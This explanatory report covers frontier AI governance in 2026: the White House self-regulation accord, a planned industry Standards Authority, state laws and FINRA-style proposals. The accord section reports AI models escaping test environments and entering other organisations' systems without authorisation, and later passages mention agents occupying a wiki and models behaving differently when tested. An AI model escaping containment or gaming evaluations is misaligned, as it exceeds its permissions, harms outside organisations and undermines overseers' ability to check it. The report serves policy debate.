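# Industry self-regulation and delegated certification as precedents for governing frontier AI

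## What self-regulation and delegated certification are, and how frontier AI is overseen now

In industry self-regulation, an industry writes, and usually polices, the rules for its own members. Delegated certification is a narrower arrangement in which a regulator authorises a company's own staff to determine, on the regulator's behalf, that the company's product meets the law. Governments have relied on one or the other for decades, in fields as different as stockbroking and aircraft design. In 2026 the US government chose self-regulation for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several of the companies that make these models (frontier developers) signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September, and three of them are planning their own standards body. Supporters and critics of these plans both cite the record of older industries.

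### The range of arrangements

People use "self-regulation" for quite different schemes, which vary in who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them, and who punishes companies that don't. The table lists schemes roughly from least to most government involvement.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | The companies or their trade association | Each company, if anyone | Usually no one; at most the association expels a member |
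| Industry body with peer evaluation | The industry body | Teams that include staff of other member companies | The body, mainly through ratings and pressure from other members |
| External audit | The company, a standards body or a legislature | An outside organisation that the company hires | Whoever relies on the audit: investors, customers, a court, sometimes a regulator |
| Delegated certification | A government agency | The company's own staff, with the agency's authorisation | The agency |
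| Reliance on internal models | The agency sets the requirement; the company's model supplies the numbers | The company measures; the agency approves and reviews the model | The agency |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | The industry body, subject to an agency's veto or changes | The body's own examiners | The body, with the agency behind it |
| Direct regulation | A legislature or agency | The agency's inspectors | The agency or the courts |

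In peer evaluation, a team that includes staff from a company's competitors or counterparts inspects the company's operations. An external auditor is an outside organisation that a company hires to check whether its safety measures exist and work. An internal model is a firm's own statistical model of its risk, which the regulator accepts as the basis for the firm's obligations. For example, a bank whose model shows less risk may hold less capital against losses. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members. It counts as supervised if a government agency oversees it and can veto or change those rules.

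The order is debatable. An aviation agency that delegates certification still writes the safety standards, whereas the agency overseeing an SRO mostly reviews rules that the industry drafted. An external audit can be a purely private arrangement or a legal duty backed by criminal penalties. Most industries also combine arrangements from several rows. American nuclear plants, for example, answer to both an industry body and a federal regulator with its own inspectors.

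A government backstop is a public authority able and willing to impose its own rules or penalties if the industry's arrangement fails. Delegated certification, internal models and supervised SROs include one, at least formally. A voluntary code has one only if an outside authority is paying attention.

### Why governments rely on industry, and the danger in it

Agencies often hand work to industry because they lack the people to do it. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress that ending the agency's reliance on manufacturers for certification tests would take an estimated 10,000 new employees and nearly $2 billion. MPR News' *Not just airplanes* reports these figures and describes similar arrangements at other agencies. The Federal Railroad Administration allows self-certification of train conductors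 and engineers. The Food and Drug Administration judges new drugs on data from tests that the drug makers run.

Agencies' limits go beyond staff and money. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, a left-leaning research group, told MPR News that they also lack the technological capacity to keep up with the industries they oversee. The company that built a product usually understands it best, and it can change an internal procedure in weeks, while a federal rule may take years.

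Both points have been raised about AI. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the companies should police themselves because the models were "very complex" and very hard for an outsider to get into. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that advances in the technology had helped make an earlier House task force's AI proposals obsolete. Duball reports both remarks in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

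The danger is that checkers benefit from approving what they check. An engineer who certifies an employer's aircraft works for a company that wants to deliver it on time. An auditor who fails a client may lose the client. Standards can slip even when checkers are honest, if they resolve doubtful cases in favor of approval.

Regulators can also be subject to capture, in which a rule-maker or checker serves the interests of the companies it should be checking. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, told MPR News that this may happen when officials expect to work for the industry in a few years, which gives them a reason not to upset it. His example was the federal bureau that oversees offshore drilling, which let rig owners carry out their own annual certifications. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the Obama administration made well operators hire independent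 third parties for safety checks. By 2019 the first Trump administration was trying to loosen that requirement.

Voluntary schemes have two more weaknesses. One is free-riding, in which a company benefits from others' safety efforts, for example through public trust, without making its own. The other is adverse selection, in which a scheme with weak entry and exit rules tends to attract the companies with the most to hide, because they gain the most from a membership badge. People disagree about how often any of these problems occur in practice. Peter Van Doren of the libertarian Cato Institute told MPR News that delegation had gone largely unnoticed because, with a few exceptions, it worked.

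### The industries that people cite

The precedents come from seven fields.

- In aircraft certification, the FAA authorised Boeing's own employees to find that much of the 737 MAX met federal safety standards, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other.
- In nuclear power, US utilities responded to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect each member's plants with the help of staff from other utilities.
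- In chemicals, American manufacturers adopted a voluntary code called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.
- In banking, regulators before the 2008 financial crisis let large banks use internal models to work out how much capital they had to hold.
- In auditing, companies choose and pay the accountants who check their books, and Congress tightened the rules after the energy trader Enron collapsed in 2001 with accounts that its auditor had approved.
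- In social media, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded a joint forum in 2017 to help one another find and remove terrorist content.
- Among supervised bodies, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) makes and enforces rules for US brokers, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation does the same for the power grid, each under a federal agency.

### The White House accord

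On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (the White House accord). Jensen Huang signed for the chip maker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google. xAI now belongs to SpaceX (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), so later announcements list SpaceX instead.

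The accord followed security incidents at the signatories. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also reported models reaching beyond their test environments, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

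Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets them out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
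2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

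The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. According to the text, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." NPR reported that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had already promised to do it.

In the table's terms, the accord is a voluntary code that includes an external audit. Johnson described the commitments as voluntary, and Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The four layers do not really provide for mutual policing, however. Three operate inside the company, and the fourth is an auditor that the company picks. None sends one developer's staff to inspect another's work, as peer evaluation would. The regular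 meetings are the closest the accord comes to mutual policing.

The September document had no dates. The companies agreed to dates on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the commitments. Each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Each will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board committee is less firm than the others. The White House said the companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

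The order of these dates is a little odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. This may do no harm, as auditors need time to plan. But as Stan pointed out, there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline on the list before any outsider has completed an assessment.

The accord also has no penalties. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". He told reporters that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse of the models. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that can ordinarily act against a company for deceiving the public about its own practices.

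Two smaller gaps affect how useful the audits will be. The commitments that Webindia123 reports set no standard for an auditor's independence or competence, and they do not require the findings to be published or sent to a government agency. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a separate plan that might fill the first of those gaps. It goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation, modelled on FINRA, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry, because the body would need to attract world-class technical staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google,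 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The three companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Rival companies had been lobbying. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). By late September the three were going ahead "on their own, without government oversight", in the words of The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

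*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, gives a fuller account of that reporting in Chinese. The Standards Authority would support third-party testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and spell out how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary promises. It would also accredit independent auditors. This could connect it with the accord, because six companies must find an auditor by the end of December and no body yet exists to decide who is qualified.

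As of September, the working group had not settled whether the Authority should run tests itself or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Department of Commerce that already tests some frontier models. Some members doubted that the office had the resources for the testing that frontier models now need. There were also no membership rules yet. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models (models released for anyone to run), though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had by then accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

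The Standards Authority would therefore be less like FINRA than it sounds. FINRA is a supervised SRO that brokers have to obey. The Standards Authority would have no agency above it, and Stan notes that the companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have. Under the September plan, it belongs nearer the top of the table, among industry bodies that depend on their members' cooperation. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have launched, and there has been no public sign that the federal version has been revived.

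### The binding state laws

No federal statute imposes comparable duties on frontier developers, but three states have passed laws that do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though only from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies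 still largely write the frameworks themselves. The laws may not last in their present form, because Congress has tried several times to override state AI rules and an executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge conflicting ones in court.

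## The case for letting industry bodies set and check safety standards

Supporters of industry-run oversight think the people who build frontier models are best placed to write and update the safety rules for them. They disagree about how much government involvement is needed. The Trump administration asks the companies to police themselves voluntarily. Google, Demis Hassabis and the legal researcher Mark Thomas want a government-supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO), usually modeled on FINRA. The SRO's rules would eventually bind every frontier developer.

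### Voluntary self-policing

The administration's case relies on the companies' own motives. On the day of the accord, Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the executives understood they had to do it, the Associated Press reported. He also praised them for a technology he expected to bring enormous growth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms: companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

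The government keeps an informal role in this version. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the companies. Two weeks earlier he had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Officials also showed that they could act without a new statute. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The government could therefore intervene if self-regulation failed, but no one has written down when the president would do so.

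Supporters also value speed, an argument that predates Trump's accord. When the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right* (2023) argued that companies and officials can write and refine such promises much faster than laws. The 2026 accord fits that description, since its signatories added dates to it in about two months.

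In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. In August, in the institute's *Cato's Londoño*, Londoño criticized a voluntary framework for testing models that the White House, unlike the parties to the accord, had not published. Londoño argued that the framework would reassure no one and seemed to skip the question of what the rules were supposed to achieve.

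Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) provide the fullest historical evidence in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They studied industry consortia in aviation and nuclear power, in which competing firms work together on safety. Drawing on regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories, they found that consortia had been key to better safety in both industries. They think AI consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group to which most leading developers belong, could likewise apply companies' expertise and money to new risks without overburdening the companies. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they don't seem to regard consortia as a replacement for government.

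*Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) proposes an AI counterpart to one such group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which US airlines, manufacturers and officials study safety data together. AI companies mostly work on safety separately and wait for something to go wrong, as early aviation companies did. The new group would bring them together with regulators and academics to act sooner. However, aviation and nuclear power already had federal safety regulators when their consortia formed, so both are examples of voluntary work on top of binding rules.

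*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article from George Washington University, favors a more demanding private version, in which industry bodies have enforceable rulebooks, audits and real penalties, but there is no new agency. Such a body could expel a member or withdraw a certificate that customers insist on, and the government could help by tying its own purchases to the body's standards. The article favors this approach partly because Congress is slow and recent Supreme Court decisions have made agency rules easier to challenge. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) expresses less confidence in purely private arrangements and argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

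### The proposals for a supervised body

A supervised SRO would have both. In April, Thomas's *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) proposed that Congress require every frontier developer to join one body with power to write rules, inspect members and suspend models. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) linked to Thomas's article and proposed a similar "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO.

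On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a Standards Body that would be voluntary at first. Developers would share models with it up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

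Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported on a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). According to Claims Journal, the plan was aimed at AI companies, which wanted something more predictable than June's improvised restrictions, and Wall Street firms, which wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks. At the end of the month, Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, worked out the SRO idea in more detail and changed parts of the April design.

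| Proposal | Supervising agency | Funding | Board | Would it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | A new agency | Fees from developers | One seat per developer, plus independent directors | Yes, by statute |
| Google, June | Open; suggestions include Commerce, Treasury and Energy | Industry | Independent directors and industry representatives | Yes |
| Hassabis, July | Federal oversight, agency not named | Mostly industry | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | After a voluntary period |
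| Treasury-backed plan, July | SEC | Undecided | Not reported | Not reported |
| Thomas, late July | A new supervisor within Commerce, built from the existing AI testing office | A levy on computing providers | Elected industry members and an independent majority | Yes, by statute; a voluntary forerunner could start earlier |

Thomas's revisions mostly weaken individual developers' control over the body. Elected seats make it harder for one company to push through rules that suit it, and a levy on computing dilutes the influence that comes with funding it.

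The general idea had wide support by July. Claims Journal reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's recommendations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the FAA that would have the power, from its first day, to block a model's release.

### Expertise, pay and speed

Thomas first argues that, to judge a model's risks, a regulator needs to know about its training data, its training methods and the results of internal safety tests. Companies keep much of this secret, and some of it is know-how that insiders have never written down. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could borrow developers' staff for the committees that draft its rules. The main precedent is finance, where the SEC has worked through SROs since 1934. Thomas adds that Congress has also used SROs for futures trading, the power grid and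 horse racing, and takes this as a sign that they suit fields too technical and fast-moving for an agency. Congress's choices are weaker evidence for SROs than a good safety record would be.

Google's list of precedents is longer and looser. Alongside FINRA and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, it includes state bar associations, the American Medical Association and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Google describes all of these as private bodies that write and enforce binding rules for their members, subject to a government agency's veto. That description fits FINRA well. It fits the American Medical Association less well, because state boards license doctors, who can practise without joining the association. The PCAOB isn't really an example of industry self-regulation either, because the SEC appoints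 its board.

Supporters also argue that an industry body could pay salaries that government agencies can't. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay civil servants. Industry fees give FINRA, for example, a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, according to Thomas. Google also wants market-rate salaries, and notes that the body's staff could hold the security clearances needed to see classified information.

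FINRA is also a precedent for changing rules quickly. It can put a minor rule change into effect as soon as it publishes the change. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the SEC can reverse the change within the same period. Rewriting a whole rule often takes a few months. Thomas would use the faster process to update AI benchmarks and testing procedures, and Hassabis suggests revising the tests perhaps every quarter.

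Thomas gives an example of how the rules might work. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, the developer would have to run a specified series of further tests and submit the results before release. If the developer released the model without doing so, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the supervising agency could sue if the SRO did nothing.

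An SRO that can move quickly may still choose not to. Thomas admits that, without pressure, its best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. Thomas's remedy combines powers held by two existing supervisors. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the power grid's SRO to propose a standard on a given subject, but it can't impose consequences for an inadequate response. The SEC can change an SRO's rules itself. Thomas would let the AI supervisor request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the industry's answer fell short. If Thomas is right that industry needs this threat, the promise of speed is weaker for a voluntary body, because it has no supervisor to threaten it.

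### Rivalry and shared losses

Thomas blames competition for the lack of safety. A company that spends longer on testing releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs for its next model. Thomas cites Anthropic's decision to abandon a unilateral safety guarantee and OpenAI's cuts to pre-release testing time. If the same rules bound every developer, none would fall behind by following them. FINRA is the precedent, because it can hold more than 3,000 fiercely competing brokers to common standards. The same reasoning counts against relying on the accord, because a company that honors it thoroughly can still fall behind one that does the minimum.

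Competition might help with enforcement, however. Any given rule burdens some developers more than others, so Thomas expects that some company will always gain when the SRO enforces it. This seems plausible, though Thomas cites no historical case for it. But a company would presumably push hardest for the rules that hurt its rivals most, which may not be the ones that matter most for safety.

The idea that one company's disaster damages all the others comes mainly from nuclear power, where utilities help inspect one another's plants. Reddy, writing about insurance and liability for AI, attributes part of the utilities' interest in one another's safety to the Price-Anderson Act. The Act requires each operator to buy as much private insurance as it can get, and makes every operator liable for extra premiums if any of them has a major accident. Reddy concludes that shared liability gives companies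 a strong reason to monitor their peers.

AI developers have no such arrangement, but trouble at one can still spread to others. After the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Fable 5, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, as Thomas recounts. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that credible self-regulation can make economic sense for frontier developers. The strength of that incentive is less clear without shared liability.

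### A board outside government

The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* gave supporters a newer argument. According to Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, the president can now remove the leaders of all federal agencies at will, except those of the Federal Reserve. A private board might therefore be more independent than a public regulator.

Thomas would give board members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. The model is FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A new member would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto candidates but not pick them.

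Gadinis agrees about agencies but doubts that a supervised SRO would escape the problem, since its supervisor would still work for the president. Gadinis's precedent comes from accounting, where professional bodies set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in London in 1973. It remained a club for a quarter of a century, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 the standard-setters worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities gained a veto over appointments, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

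Gadinis thinks this shows that an independent private board can write rules that governments trust. But the club reformed only after a public agency withheld recognition that the club wanted, so the example still depends on a government having some leverage.

Thomas's design has the opposite problem, because a supervisor that can write a rule when the industry stalls can also write one for political reasons. Thomas would confine the supervisor's changes to listed subjects, require public comment and stated reasons, and let courts settle disputes. These limits would reduce political interference, though probably not end it.

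### What supporters concede

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including some they might make for safety reasons. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust law as the main legal limit on private governance, and Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety coordination. Hassabis's plan may need such an exception most, because the Standards Body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories.

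Thomas also says the full design needs a statute to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional limit on handing public power to private bodies, an SRO's rules can't take effect without government approval. Before such a statute passes, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that is exempt from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that follow the resulting standards.

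The first checks would be fairly weak. Under Google's proposal, auditors would initially assess only whether a company had followed its own published safety framework. The company could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, and the report would go confidentially to the FARO. Walker (2026) describes the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Hassabis expects the body to develop its first tests in consultation with developers. It would later need tests developers had not seen, so that they could not tune their models to pass.

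Thomas acknowledges scandals under financial self-regulatory organizations, including Bernie Madoff's fraud, but replies that they led to reforms. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, which would make each one easier to watch but would also concentrate power in a few influential companies. Foreign models are another gap, because a determined user could still reach them even if US rules blocked them.

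Thomas concedes that an SRO may not be strictly necessary. In theory, Congress could give an ordinary regulator high salaries, industry funding, faster rulemaking and committees of industry experts. Thomas argues that Congress has never done this for a direct regulator but has done it repeatedly for SROs. This is slightly overstated, because Congress has given direct regulators some of them separately. Drug makers' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration, for example, and the SEC can pay its staff above the normal civil service scale. But no agency has all of these advantages, so Thomas's preference for an SRO rests partly on a prediction about what Congress would pass.

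## The case against relying on industry, and the doubt that the precedents apply

Some opponents of industry-run oversight want government to write the rules, with industry bodies in a minor supporting role. Others worry that large developers would use a joint body against smaller competitors. Aircraft, reactors and brokers may also be too unlike frontier AI for their history to support either side.

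### Public regulation first

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) argues from financial history that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role in governing AI but can't replace public oversight. Steele is a former US Treasury official. Google, Hassabis and Thomas also take their main precedent from finance.

FINRA's history gives Steele some support. According to the Cato Institute, experience with its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, showed that self-regulation fell short of what regulation needed to achieve. In 1975 Congress responded by giving the SEC more power to change the private bodies' rules, write its own rules and enforce the law directly. FINRA is therefore a precedent for industry rules overseen by a strong agency, and the planned Standards Authority would have no such agency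 above it.

A second argument concerns risks that no single company can manage. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes self-regulation in technology as necessary but insufficient, partly because good risk management inside each firm may still miss dangers to the whole system. For example, two AI developers could each test their own agents carefully without learning how the two sets of agents interact. An industry body could test this, but only on the models of companies that joined. The magazine also says that hardly any attempt at self-regulation in technology has succeeded, with the possible exception of Japanese gaming.

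Another objection concerns who gets to decide how much risk is acceptable. Frontier AI could harm people who never bought or used it, and they have no vote in an industry body. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, accepts that the safety risks are real but objects that the companies warning about them are also asking for more room to regulate themselves. Wilkins wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. Better expertise inside the industry wouldn't answer this objection. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but their training gives them no special authority over how much of that risk the public should accept.

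"Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked in remarks that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published in August. "No, thanks!" Gates wants mandatory reviews of any AI system that people could use to design new molecules and start a pandemic, because a few people with access to advanced AI might be able to start one. If that is right, one capable developer that stays out of a voluntary scheme could undo the care taken by all the others.

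Gates returned to the subject in September, telling NBC that AI was powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths (Constantin, *Bill Gates warns AI could cause a billion deaths*, 2026). He said law enforcement and politicians had to help decide on safeguards and monitoring, and that this "has to be a required thing" (Geo News, *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*, 2026). He added that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough". Two days after the interview aired, Trump signed an accord that relies on self-regulation. But Gates's claim was closer to the truth than the accord suggests, because Thomas, Google and Hassabis all want binding rules eventually.

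Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs and now a technology investor, expects public pressure to end self-regulation by AI companies. At a conference in Amsterdam on 24 September, he said companies would not be able to "carry on marking your own homework" for another 10 or 20 years. Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, reports that Clegg saw an "almost pitchfork rebellion" in the cancellation of US data center projects. He thought it would get worse without baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody. Clegg was predicting political events more than arguing that self-regulation is unsafe, and he did not think the standards had to include testing before release. Gates's mandatory reviews would be considerably stricter.

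Advocates of public regulation also fear that industry schemes delay laws, which one supporter of self-regulation presents as an advantage. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, proposed voluntary ratings for AI models, based on the Motion Picture Association's film ratings. Sacks said on a podcast in August that the association had prevented more intrusive government intervention by promoting standards, according to 张 in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting. The White House was then choosing between Sacks's plan and a body like FINRA. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that neither was a government regulator.

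The usual reply is that binding rules would slow American companies and help China. Trump has made this argument and called the push for new AI laws a "hoax". Gates answered that safeguards would not dramatically hinder the industry. That depends a great deal on the safeguards. A duty to report incidents would presumably take far less time than a mandatory review before every release.

Europe has the most developed public rules for frontier models, but they are too new to provide much evidence. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially (by trying to make them misbehave), assess risks across the EU and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model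 or restrict its availability. By 25 September, Constantin had found no report of any enforcement action, though OpenAI had filed an incident report about its own agents, which had occupied a German wiki.

Seven weeks is a short time in which to expect a fine. But the European example shows that public regulation doesn't end the reliance on industry, since the developer still runs most of the tests and has to report its own incidents. The law adds a penalty for withholding information and lets officials check for themselves. Clegg called the Act a "dog's dinner" because lawmakers had drafted it before ChatGPT existed and then added provisions for generative AI. An industry body could make the same mistake, but it could probably correct it faster than the EU can amend a law.

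### The incumbency objection

A strict standards body can still favor the companies that founded it. The established developers would probably base its tests on methods they already use, so competitors that use other methods would have to adapt. Testing also has fixed costs, which would protect larger companies even if no one intended that. A program costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $100 million.

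Joint decisions about timing raise a more serious problem. A coordinated slowdown might be the most valuable thing Hassabis's proposed body ever did, but even with an antitrust exception, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a pause was for safety or to protect someone's market share. Gomez of Cohere presumably had this sort of thing in mind when he spoke of a "cartel". Clegg made the related point in Amsterdam that generative AI already concentrates power in a few hands because it needs so much capital.

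Under the reported plan, the Standards Authority's first evaluations would leave out Meta and many open-model developers. These developers would avoid the early costs, but they might also have little say in standards that later applied to them.

Meta's reported reasons for its opposition were different from this objection. Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump in the week of 17 August about a White House plan for a FINRA-style body that would review models before deployment. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Trump made the call, and Zuckerberg did not ask for the plan to be dropped outright. Zuckerberg argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. According to 张, Zuckerberg wrote in an essay the same month that delaying models by even a month would put America's lead over China at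 serious risk. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would share models for up to a month before release.

None of these reasons concerns monopoly, and Zuckerberg does not seem to have objected to every joint arrangement with rivals. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the White House accord during a state dinner the week before the signing. The accounts of the call and the dinner rest on unnamed sources, so they are weak evidence of motive. If they are accurate, Zuckerberg resisted a body with power over releases and then helped to shape an accord that did not include such a body.

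The incumbency objection doesn't clearly favor public regulation either. A government license would also have fixed costs, and large companies can lobby an agency just as they can run an industry committee. But an agency has to give reasons for its rules and defend them in court, and competitors would not be reading one another's unreleased test results. Exempting small developers, as New York does with a revenue threshold, is a partial remedy. But a company with modest revenue can release a dangerous model, so each exemption trades some safety for competition. Seats for outsiders, published entry rules and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of favoring incumbents without that tradeoff. The objection is a reasonable prediction, but no one can test it until the Standards Authority has membership rules.

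### Whether the older industries are comparable

Both sides rely on precedents. Supporters cite FINRA and the nuclear industry's inspections. Steele cites financial crises, and Gates wants an international organization with elements of nuclear inspection and aviation regulation, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). A skeptic can reply to all of them that an arrangement that worked in one industry will work in another only if the conditions that made it work are also present there. Frontier AI lacks at least three conditions that helped in aviation and, to varying degrees, elsewhere: agreed tests, stable products and a long accident record.

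Aircraft certification relies on agreed pass-fail tests that frontier AI lacks. Before the FAA certifies an airliner, the manufacturer has to show that its structure can bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Engineers may argue about how to calculate that load, but a wing that breaks too early fails the test no matter who employs the inspector. An AI developer can measure how well a model answers questions about pathogens, but there is no agreed score at which release becomes unacceptable. Without one, an honest inspector and a lenient one can both defend their verdicts. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it.

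AI products also change faster than aircraft. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and Boeing still builds versions of it, so inspectors have had decades to learn the design's weaknesses. AI developers often replace their leading models within months. Even an unchanged model can pose new risks after a customer connects it to new tools or lets it work unattended, so people may no longer be using an approved system in the way evaluators tested it.

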